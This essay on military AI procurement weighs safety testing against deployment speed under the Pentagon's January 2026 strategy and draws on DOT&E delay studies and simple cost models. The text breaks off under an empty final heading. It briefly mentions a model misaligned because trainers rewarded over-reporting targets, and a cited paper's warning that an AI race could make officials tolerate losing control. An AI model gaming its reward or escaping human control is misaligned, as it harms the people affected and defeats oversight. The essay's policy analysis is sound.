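# Putting safety before speed in military AI, and the transparency that could make it credible

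## How militaries acquire, test and approve AI

Military artificial intelligence is AI that armed forces use to plan or conduct operations, for instance to find targets, steer weapons, sort intelligence or direct units. The term excludes AI used for payroll and other office work, even when the underlying software is the same. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, makes the same distinction because AI in operations raises concerns under international law that most back-office software does not.

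Armed forces buy much of their AI software from companies. Before they field it, they test whether it works, fails safely and suits its users. Testing takes time, and many governments feel they have little. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) favored speed in the AI strategy it issued in January (Department of War, 2026). A policy that put safety first would delay deployment if testing needed more time. Outsiders would then need a way to check that a military had followed the policy, which is hard when so many test results stay secret.

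### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Ukraine's AI-enabled drones come close to this definition. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine has turned to drones that carry out part of an attack on their own, as Goussac and Boulanin describe. A drone meets the definition if its software picks the target, but not if the pilot picks it and the software only flies the last stretch. The two kinds of drone can look identical from the outside because the difference is in their code.

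A decision-support system recommends targets, routes or plans to a person, who decides. Goussac and Boulanin cite a 2024 Guardian report that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets in Gaza. They caution that precise information about AI in recent wars is scarce, which makes the technology's effect hard to judge. How much protection the person adds depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to reject a recommendation.

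Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually built by commercial companies and are not designed for any one military task. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, offers generative AI models to the department's 3 million personnel. A model that a clerk uses for office work, such as drafting a leave form, becomes military AI when an intelligence officer uses it to summarise reports on an enemy brigade, and this can happen without the department buying or testing anything new.

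Militaries rarely acquire AI as a separate item. A single weapon may contain several AI components, and these may come inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many units share.

### The procurement cycle

Procurement is how a military turns a need into equipment or a service. Goussac and Boulanin divide the typical cycle into six phases. The table illustrates them with an imaginary purchase of software that spots vehicles in drone video.

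| Phase | What happens | Where testing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | Commanders report that analysts cannot watch all the video they receive | Not yet |
| 2. Specification of technical requirements | Staff write down which vehicles the software must find, in what weather, with how many misses and false alarms | Staff fix the standard for every later test |
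| 3. Exploration of suppliers and call for tenders | The ministry invites companies to bid | Companies offer their own trial results |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Officials compare the bids and choose one | Officials may try out the competing products |
| 5. Contract and delivery management | The company adapts and delivers the software | Developmental testing, operational testing and acceptance |
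| 6. Review | The ministry compares performance in service with the original need | Monitoring, and new tests after changes |

Most testing happens in phase five, but what it can show depends on the work done in phase two. If no one has set a written limit on false alarms, testers have no standard to judge the product by and the supplier has no contractual duty to fix it. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want militaries to settle "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids.

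The cycle developed around ships, aircraft and vehicles, and it is slow. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon expected 79 of its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. In 2019 the average was 10 years, for 82 programmes. Since January 2020 US programme offices have been able to choose among several acquisition pathways, including quicker ones for urgent needs and for software. With software, the six phases often overlap and repeat. The Pentagon has also changed the start of the cycle. The Defense Acquisition University's (DAU's) *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a new process for setting joint requirements in January 2026.

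### Testing, acceptance and authority to operate

In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the government check a design against its specification and look for faults while there is still time to correct them. In operational testing, the government runs the trials itself, under conditions close to those of combat. The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, is a field test to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. (There is also live-fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.)

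The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional order of testing for aircraft. A design that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, after which it is either cleared for fielding or sent back if it fails.

The Javelin anti-tank missile shows why the second set of trials exists. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reports that testers had Army troops carry the missile as far as they would on a real mission before firing it. Missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed external wiring harness, and the Army redesigned the part. Firing missiles fresh from the crate might never have revealed the fault.

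The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, demanded that march; the Army had not asked for it. Congress created the office in 1983, after reports that the officials who bought weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing the operational tests, that the tests were inadequate, and that new systems performed poorly in the field. At the time of that debate, the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* quoted a congressional staffer who compared the department to "students who not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well". The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and by law the Director and the staff are independent of everyone in the department responsible for acquisition.

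Acceptance is the step in which the customer checks that the delivered product meets the contract's requirements and then takes it over. A product can pass acceptance and still fail when troops use it if those requirements were wrong.

Software also needs a security approval, called an authority to operate. A senior official decides that the system may run on a given military network, usually for a limited period, and accepts the remaining cybersecurity risks on the organisation's behalf. The approval is meant to protect the network and its data. The official does not assess how accurately the software does its job, so a decision-support system can hold an authority to operate and still give bad advice.

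### Why AI fits the cycle badly

AI products change while people test them, whereas hardware stays fairly stable. According to Goussac and Boulanin, representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American companies that sell AI to militaries, told the defence committee of the British House of Commons that product timelines in their sector run to weeks or months. If a supplier replaced its model every month, a year of operational testing would produce results for a version about a dozen releases old.

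It is also unclear how much of an earlier evaluation still applies after a system changes. The Javelin missile went through more than 50 design changes between its first operational test in 1993 and the decision on full production in 1997, and DOT&E insisted on testing it again. Engineers could at least list those changes, whereas retraining a model alters a great many of its internal numbers at once and can change its behaviour in cases the developer didn't mean to affect.

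Freezing the model would make testing easier but prevent it from being adapted to new conditions. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side finds countermeasures. Militaries therefore have to monitor, retrain and retest models in service, but the traditional sequence more or less ends at fielding. The committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this. Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, was one of the few cases it knew of. The Air Force added Maven's tools to a large intelligence system that was already in service, and did so outside the usual acquisition process.

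Machine-learned behaviour is also hard to specify in advance. With ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a tester can go through them. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contrasts this with AI, where the logic comes from patterns in training data and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers also cannot try every input, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible forms. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

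Testers are left to sample a system's behavior through simulation and field trials. Goussac and Boulanin note that engineers struggle to apply formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) to machine learning, and that trials give only a partial picture of how a system may fail. When a trial does reveal a failure, there may be no faulty line of code behind it.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing of AI concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer. It leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A year later, GenAI.mil made generative AI available to 3 million people.

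The last difficulty is that the military may not have the system in its possession to test. An army that buys a missile can take it to a range and fire it. "AI as a service" is closer to a subscription, in which the supplier keeps updating the model, usually through a cloud platform. Goussac and Boulanin point out that this departs from traditional procurement, which assumes that the product is fixed and finished and that the customer has it available for testing and certification. The customer may not see the training data or control when a new version arrives. The 2024 manual also calls for an independent test dataset that testers do not share with developers, which is harder to arrange if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

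### Requirements in statute and in internal policy

Congress wrote some testing duties into statute, and the Pentagon set many others itself in directives, instructions and manuals. A ministry can rewrite or waive its own rules. A waiver is a recorded decision to let a system go ahead without the evidence that a rule demands. Officials can waive a statutory duty only if the statute allows it.

Internal policy can take effect quickly. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on testing systems against cyberattack, took effect six days after Emil Michael, an under secretary, approved it on 19 February 2026. The 2024 manual on AI testing is also policy, and DOT&E may approve exceptions to it for systems under its oversight. Such policies bind staff until someone changes or waives them. Guidance is weaker because, as GAO explains, staff are generally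 free not to follow it.

The main statutory rule is section 4171 of Title 10. Under the U.S. Code, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. Low-rate production is the minimum quantity that supplies articles for the tests and gets the production base started. Several further conditions protect the quality of the test:

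- DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing before operational testing begins.
- The contractor's employees may not take part in conducting the test, except in roles that the Pentagon plans for them when the system goes to war.
- An assessment that rests only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count.
- DOT&E must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defence committees receive the report in exactly the form in which the Secretary of Defense does.

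The rule is strict, but it limits how many units of a major weapon the Pentagon may build and does not forbid early use. If the department sends such a system into operation before the production decision, DOT&E must deliver the report "as soon as practicable", but the system can be in use in the meantime. The rule also fits software poorly. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so there may be no step from low-rate to full-rate production where the law would apply.

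A model that arrives as an update or a subscription may therefore never come under section 4171, and the tests it faces will depend largely on internal policy. The January 2026 strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to GovCIO Media, may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. In remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers, along with authority to operate.

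## What putting safety before speed commits a military to

A military puts safety before speed if it delays deployment whenever evidence of safety is missing and never accepts less evidence to meet a deadline. It doesn't have to test forever or remove every risk, and it may field a system as soon as the system meets the standard. But the commitment means little until someone writes down which harms count, who must be protected from them, how much risk is tolerable, and what happens when the evidence is late.

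### What counts as a safety failure

Because weapons exist to cause harm, "safe" here means that a system causes no harm that its users did not intend. The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has "mishap" as its key term, meaning an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage.

If the imaginary software that spots vehicles in drone video labels an ambulance as an armoured carrier and a crew fires on the ambulance, that is a safety failure. It is also a security failure if the enemy caused the error by tampering with the training data, because security means protection against deliberate attacks on the system. Reliability means doing the job consistently. Software that crashes every morning is unreliable but may hurt no one, and software can consistently mistake ambulances for carriers. Lawfulness depends on what people do with the system.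 If the software correctly reports an ambulance and the commander orders the strike anyway, the attack is almost certainly unlawful even though the software worked.

AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a model's behaviour matches the goals that its developers and users intend. For example, a model would be misaligned if it had learned to over-report carriers because its trainers rewarded it for finding them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, insist on distinguishing alignment from safety. They argue that a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still be hazardous.

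The distinction matters because the Department of War's January 2026 strategy told staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", without defining the term. It could mean only that a model's goals are slightly wrong, which would exclude the ambulance, or it could cover almost any failure. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

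### Whose safety

The 2012 standard puts the military's own people and property first. In its foreword, the department commits itself to protecting personnel from accidental death and defence systems from accidental damage. The standard mentions the public later, in the paragraph on identifying hazards. The department added a definition of civilian harm when it amended the standard in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. They followed a 2022 action plan on civilian harm, which called for design features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The new definition covers civilian deaths from military operations whether or not anyone intended them, so it includes deaths that a commander foresaw and the law permitted.

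The standard is poorly suited to assessing risks to strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees a reason to strike first. Its most severe category starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million and has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one mechanic and a fault that could start a war would fall in the same category unless officials approved a scale of their own.

These interests also conflict. An automatic gun that holds its fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain protects airliners but exposes the troops beside it to attack. If a policy puts safety first without specifying whose, the engineer who adjusts the gun's settings will end up choosing whom to protect.

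### Three rules with one name

Officials could describe any of three rules as "safety first". The first is a gate, which keeps a system out of service until it has the required evidence. Civil industries have gates with numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

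The Department of Defense has something like a gate for software, but an official can let a system through without the required evidence. The worse the possible mishap and the more control the software has, the more analysis and testing a programme must do. If a programme skips that work on the most critical software, it must record the risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal acceptance of the risk. The essential part is that missing evidence counts against the system, but much depends on how often officials accept the risk anyway. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal comment on the January strategy, argues that the new waiver board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

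When officials instead weigh safety against speed, they estimate the losses from a delay and from a failure, and pick the date with the lowest total. The 2012 standard also leans toward this approach. It defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within constraints that include time and cost, and acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. Another problem is that the people making the estimates often want the system.

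When officials fix a deployment date, testers can do only what fits before it. The January strategy requires the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The Department of War also ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but the unclassified text includes none for errors or accidents. Meanwhile, a faulty update could now reach more people. The Decoder puts daily users of GenAI.mil at 1.5 million in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch.

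An official working to a fixed date can truthfully report that testing came before fielding. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take far longer than the timescales she saw in four Pentagon contracts for frontier models, though she acknowledged that some experiments and research projects may need neither. The rules are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the tests are unfinished on the planned day. If passing the tests is a condition of fielding, the system waits. If officials weigh safety against speed, they weigh them again, and if the date is fixed, they field the system anyway.

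### What a month of testing buys

An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Each month of delay costs 1 unit. The chance of a serious failure starts at 20% and halves with each month of testing. A failure costs H units, so H is the harm expressed in months of delay. After a wait of t months, the total expected cost is

t + 0.2 × 2^(−t) × H

Suppose H is 40. Fielding the system immediately gives an expected loss of 8 units, all from failure. One month of testing lowers the total to 5, with 1 from delay and 4 from failure. The total is 4 after two months (2 + 2) or three months (3 + 1) and 4.5 after four, so the best wait is two to three months. If H is only 4, fielding immediately gives an expected loss of 0.8 and one month of testing raises the total to 1.4, so it is best not to wait.

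A gate that opens when the chance of failure has fallen to 5% would open after two months, whatever the value of H, compared with one month for a fixed date.

| Rule | H = 4 | H = 40 | H = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing, with the best wait | 0.8 (no wait) | 4 (two or three months) | 7.25 (six months) |
| Gate at 5% (two months) | 2.2 | 4 | 22 |
| Fixed date (one month) | 1.4 | 5 | 41 |

At H = 40, the gate adds no extra cost. At H = 4, it nearly triples the cost, and at H = 400, it allows the system to be released much too early. A single gate for all military AI would therefore be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A sensible gate would be stricter when the possible harm is greater.

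The table makes weighing look better than it is, because it assumes that officials know H. If they believe H is 4 when it is really 40, they field the system at once and lose 8 units instead of 4. If they believe it is 40 when it is really 4, they wait two months and lose 2.2 units instead of 0.8. Underestimating the harm therefore adds 4 units of loss, while overestimating it adds 1.4. That is a reason to prefer a gate when nobody trusts the estimates, even though a perfectly informed official would do better without one.

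"Speed first" is then a claim about numbers. In the example, the first month of testing is worth the delay only if H is more than 10. Someone who wants to skip it is claiming that a failure would do less harm than ten months of delay, that testing finds little, or that delay does more harm than it seems to (a rival's progress would count here, as more harm per month). Any of these may be true of a particular system, but the January strategy contains no figures for them.

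Some of the better arguments for haste concern uses of AI where mistakes do little harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* points to contracts that AI could help draft in hours instead of weeks, and to better prediction of maintenance problems. A botched draft is an annoyance, and a month's delay could easily do more harm, but the same reasoning does not apply to software that picks targets.

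### Hard cases

Delaying a weapon can cause deaths. Suppose a base loses two soldiers a month to drones, and an automatic gun would end those losses but might have a fault that makes it shoot down a friendly aircraft. The chance of that is the same as before, 20% now and half that after a month. If the aircraft at risk is a helicopter with eight people aboard, fielding the gun at once means 1.6 expected deaths and waiting a month means 2.8, so the base should have the gun now.

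If the base were next to an airport, the fault could destroy an airliner carrying 200 people, and fielding the system immediately would mean 40 expected deaths. The best wait would be four months, during which eight soldiers would die, and the remaining fault risk would add 2.5 expected deaths. Many commanders would refuse to accept eight near-certain deaths to avert an accident that probably would not have happened, and the arithmetic cannot show that they are wrong to value their own troops' lives more than the passengers'.

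The crew may be able to avoid this problem by switching the gun off whenever an airliner is near, or by restricting it to small, slow targets. Either restriction lowers the harm, and the testers then have to check only that it works. The Pentagon's standard allows this, because officials can accept a risk for one configuration and one event without clearing the system for every use.

A targeting recommender makes many smaller errors, and the harm they do grows with use. If one entry in a hundred were wrong on a list as long as the one reported from Gaza, 370 people would be wrongly listed. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about errors that build on one another. They write that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models handle Arabic poorly, and that the results may feed other systems that suggest targets. If three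 steps in a chain are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 73% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, and so did not count children without phones. Most of this rests on press reports that outsiders cannot easily check.

Delay can do harm here too, since analysts working by hand may miss a rocket launcher that later fires. Still, requiring a recommender to pass safety testing before use looks right, and how strict that requirement is will depend on how well officials think the person who decides can check its output. Under MIL-STD-882E, software that could contribute to deaths but only informs an operator needs in-depth safety testing and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. If the operator must act on the display immediately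 to prevent a mishap, the software falls into a stricter category, and the programme must also analyse its design and code. An official who overestimates the operator's ability to check the software will therefore order too little testing.

A cyber-defence tool that isolates infected computers is a better candidate for early release. Attackers may already be inside the network while the tool is being tested, and if it wrongly cuts off a supply depot, staff can reconnect the depot within hours. The tool stops being a better candidate if it can also disconnect an air-defence network during a raid. The military could release it early with power over ordinary computers and hold back its other powers. The tool may also give attackers a way in. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) give attackers more openings, and they quote the Navy's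 chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

Nuclear warning is the opposite case. Existing radars and satellites already watch for missiles, so waiting for better software does little harm, while a false alarm could end in nuclear war. Yet with H set at a million, the formula gives a wait of just 17 months. That result is absurd because the formula assumes that every month of testing halves the risk, and nobody has recordings of real nuclear attacks to test against. If testing could never push the chance of failure below 1%, the expected loss would stay at 10,000 units or more however long the military waited, and it should keep the old system. A gate allows for never deploying the new software because it can stay shut. Weighing allows for this only if officials consider it as an option, and a fixed date rules it out.

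### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the wrong people are setting the risk thresholds. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and society should decide how much of that risk to bear. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

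No legislature or regulator has set such a figure for AI, and according to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have responded to its absence with their own frontier safety frameworks. In these, companies typically promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help with a cyberattack. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a capability is not the same as a hazard in a particular use, and that the frameworks contain no quantified limit on harm. Established engineering practice includes such limits. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, from 1–10% at the lowest of four levels down to 0.01% or less at the highest. A 5% gate, read as a failure rate per use, would fall in the lowest level.

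They also accuse the companies of changing the meaning of respected terms. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The threshold comes first, and the case shows that the system meets it. They complain that Google DeepMind instead derives the threshold from the safety case. An official who recognises the term may then approve a system that no one has assessed in the traditional way.

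Other researchers support parts of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. Ziosi and colleagues add that many companies judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which for some is a competitor's model. Total risk can then rise gradually even though no single release looks alarming.

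Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the best reply before the accusation was made. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they agree that limiting risk is more principled than limiting capability. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for anyone to say with confidence whether a model meets the limit, and they note that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They advise companies to define a risk threshold, use it to help work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests. They are close to Khlaaf and Myers West on who should decide, since they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

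The Pentagon's standard strengthens this reply. Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882 as an example of established thresholds, but the 2012 version states that the probability of software failure is "difficult at best" to determine. It uses severity and degree of control instead, which are proxies, much as capability is. Starr also did not see armed forces as a model of public deliberation. He thought, as Khlaaf and Myers West report, that military organisations give too much weight to collective survival and too little to the individual. The firm thresholds in this debate come mostly from civil aviation and civil nuclear power. The military standard imposes a duty to look for hazards and requires a named official to accept the risk.

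Even so, that is more than a capability test supplies, and here Khlaaf and Myers West have the stronger case. Unreliable estimates are a fair excuse when anyone might use a model for anything. The excuse is weaker once an army builds the model into a recommender with known users, sensors and area of operations, because testers can then list the hazards and count the errors. Koessler and colleagues were writing about companies' decisions to develop and release models, and their advice does not excuse a military buyer from that work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes a middle course, which is to rebuild safety cases for frontier AI on established assurance practice and add newer alignment techniques.

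Khlaaf and Myers West feared that technologists would decide how many deaths were tolerable. Since then, in its January strategy, the Department of War has demanded contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, to stop companies from setting usage limits. The decision would then fall to the department, which calls slowness the greater risk and has published no threshold of its own for these models.

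## The argument that speed must come first

In the January strategy, a six-page memorandum to senior leaders, Hegseth gave the department's reasons for preferring speed. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and "therefore speed wins". He wanted small teams to put AI in operators' hands, get feedback within days and release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The Department of War started seven "pace-setting projects", which each had to give users a first demonstration within six months and show progress every month.

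In its strongest form, the argument is that a rival is building the same tools and will not wait for the tests to finish. The side that fields them first finds targets sooner and learns from using them, so its lead grows. While testers work, soldiers do without the tool and the rival catches up. Users would discover most of the faults anyway, and engineers could then fix them. On this view, a flawed tool today is worth more than a better one next year.

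The 30-day rule for new commercial models follows the same reasoning. Hegseth said the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He only told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to arrange a delivery schedule that makes 30 days possible, so an official could hold a model back without disobeying. But CDAO ranks projects by speed and impact, which gives officials little encouragement to do so. The 30 days start at public release, so a company could give military testers more time by handing over its model earlier, though Hegseth did not ask for that.

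He also allowed no extra time for riskier uses. The same memorandum calls for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### A race with no finish line

In May, Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth had chosen in January to head CDAO, gave a House subcommittee some evidence of a race. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) cites expert estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in recent decades in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. The comparison leaves out American companies, whose capital spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025 alone, by Stanley's figures. Spending on power stations and data centres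 is also weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have fielded or how long they test it.

Some critics regard the race as largely a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In an essay against AI safety regulation, for example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The companies' financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence of a race than spending totals, but it doesn't make the claim false, and China may well be racing whatever American lobbyists say.

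How much a delay matters also depends on the kind of race. A patent race ends when one firm wins the patent, and a firm that comes second by a day may get nothing. Hegseth's race has no such end, so a month of extra testing means roughly another month of working with the older tool, or a somewhat greater loss if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

The race would end if somebody could build AI so powerful that nobody else ever caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes that possibility seriously and draws the opposite conclusion from Hegseth's. It argues that such a race would leave less time for alignment work, draw money away from safety research and encourage secrecy. Officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology because falling behind seemed worse.

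Hegseth and Stanley also say that the United States is ahead. Stanley said in September that the American technology sector "is ahead" and is "going to stay ahead", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A side with a lead can use some of it for testing, but neither man has explained how large the lead is or why none of it is available for that purpose.

### What a lead is worth in war

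Stanley cited the 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, as proof of what AI can do in combat. He wrote that two software platforms had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February. One was the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that grew out of Project Maven, and the other supplied it with data. That is more than 120 targets a day, even if the count runs from 1 February to the date of his statement.

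Stanley said in one passage that targeting timelines shrank "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". These may be different tasks, but he defined neither. He also gave no figures for mistaken targets or civilian deaths, and did not estimate how many targets the same forces would have struck without the software. His office supplies these platforms, and he was asking Congress to support large new investments in AI, so someone else needs to check his numbers.

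Even if these figures are right, they measure how fast the software works once people have it, but the argument against testing is about how soon people get it. A targeting tool that had gone through six more months of trials would have been just as quick in Iran if the trials had started early enough.

Maven itself took years, beginning in 2017 with models that picked out objects in drone video. Stanley recalls that these models were not enough, because analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens, and that engineers then joined the units to study how people made decisions. He wrote that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". That fits the view that wide and competent adoption matters more than having the newest model first. By Stanley's figures, GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users in May and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about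 one user in forty. Training the rest might do more for the armed forces than a new model every few weeks.

The war in Ukraine is a better argument for haste. Stanley pointed out that Ukraine produces millions of drones each year, many for less than $1,000, and that Ukrainians spot problems at the front and field solutions fast enough to keep up with the war. Goussac and Boulanin found that an advantage from AI there can vanish within months.

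How much harm a delay does in such a war depends on what makes the enemy adapt. If Russian engineers start on a countermeasure only after they have encountered a new drone, three months of testing postpones the drone's advantage without shortening it. But if the drone is designed to defeat a jammer that Russia will replace in six months anyway, three months of testing takes up half the drone's useful life. A vehicle that will serve for 20 years loses about 1% of its life to the same tests.

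Ukraine also gets its results quickly. If a unit flies 100 drones in a day and one in ten fails, engineers have ten failures to study by evening. This is a kind of testing, done on cheap equipment in real combat. Hegseth told his staff to approach risk "as if we were at war", but a planning tool for a war that has not started produces no comparable evidence.

A lead may matter most in computer security, where both sides are looking for the same weaknesses and whoever finds one first can repair or exploit it. Mythos, a model from the US AI company Anthropic, is good at finding such weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, reports that some National Security Agency officials think it would be much harder to find and fix flaws in military systems without Mythos. A recently departed official likened giving it up to "unilateral disarmament".

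Even so, the agency has been using Mythos on an experimental basis, which is roughly what an advocate of testing would recommend. In mid-July, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing limits on military use, the Air Force told contractors to remove all of the company's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, it told them they did not have to do so immediately. Officials who were ready to give up a leading supplier over contract terms evidently thought that some things mattered more than having the best model right away.

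### How much delay testing causes

In a January speech, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats obstacles in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's news report. The Pentagon and Congress's auditors had already examined whether testing delays weapons and mostly found that it doesn't.

The largest of these studies is DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The testing office examined 115 of the 320 programmes it oversaw in April 2014. All 115 had slipped by about six months or more and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. The delays ran up to 15 years. Most programmes were delayed for several reasons, so the counts for each reason add up to more than 115.

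| Cause of delay | Programmes affected, of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problems that testing uncovered | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the test | 26 |

Twenty-six programmes had trouble with the tests themselves, usually because a ship, a target or a test unit was unavailable. All 26 also had at least one other cause of delay. Among the 87 programmes with performance problems, the problems appeared only in developmental testing in 38, only in operational testing in 17 and in both in 32. If the Pentagon had relied on developmental testing alone, it would have missed or only partly understood the problems in 49 programmes.

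An earlier Pentagon review covered 40 programmes with significant delays. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that problems testers discovered caused delays in 37 of them. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that relayed the same findings, testing itself delayed seven programmes, and a testing problem was not the main cause in any of those.

DOT&E has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, co-signed the 2011 memo, and his side of the department was the one that complained about testers. Congress's auditors at GAO reached a similar view in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). They asked the armed services which of the 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010–2014 had had significant disputes with the office, and the services named 42. GAO studied ten of these in depth and found that DOT&E had valid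 concerns in all ten, and that three disputes had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule.

One of the three concerned the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E wanted the Navy to detonate a charge underwater near the ship before deploying it, to see what the shock would break. The trial could have delayed deployment by one to six months. The Navy had wanted to leave the trial to the next carrier in the class, which would have delayed the results by five to seven years. In May 2015 it offered to test the Ford, but only after the ship's first deployment.

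Officials from the military services complained to GAO that final approval of test plans sometimes took too long, and that DOT&E's senior staff rejected plans its working-level staff had agreed to. They also thought some of the testing DOT&E wanted was excessive. DOT&E itself estimated, from 78 programmes, that operational testing added an average of about 1% to a programme's acquisition cost.

Someone who favours speed could point to a gap in the studies. DOT&E attributes the delay to the fault rather than to the test that found it. But soldiers still waited for the equipment, and without the test, the programme might have kept to its schedule and fielded the fault. Whether the testing was worth it depends on what the 87 programmes' faults would have done in combat, which the table doesn't show.

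The studies are also about ships, aircraft, radios and missiles. A three-month trial adds about 2% to a 12-year programme but quadruples a 30-day delivery schedule. Hegseth could therefore accept every number in the table and still argue that testing is what holds up AI. To support that, he would need figures on how long AI systems wait for tests and what the tests find, and the January strategy contains none.

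Some of the recorded delays did not keep equipment from troops. DOT&E lists the Reaper drone as more than seven years late for full-rate production, but with no effect on aircraft deliveries.

### Which failures can be undone

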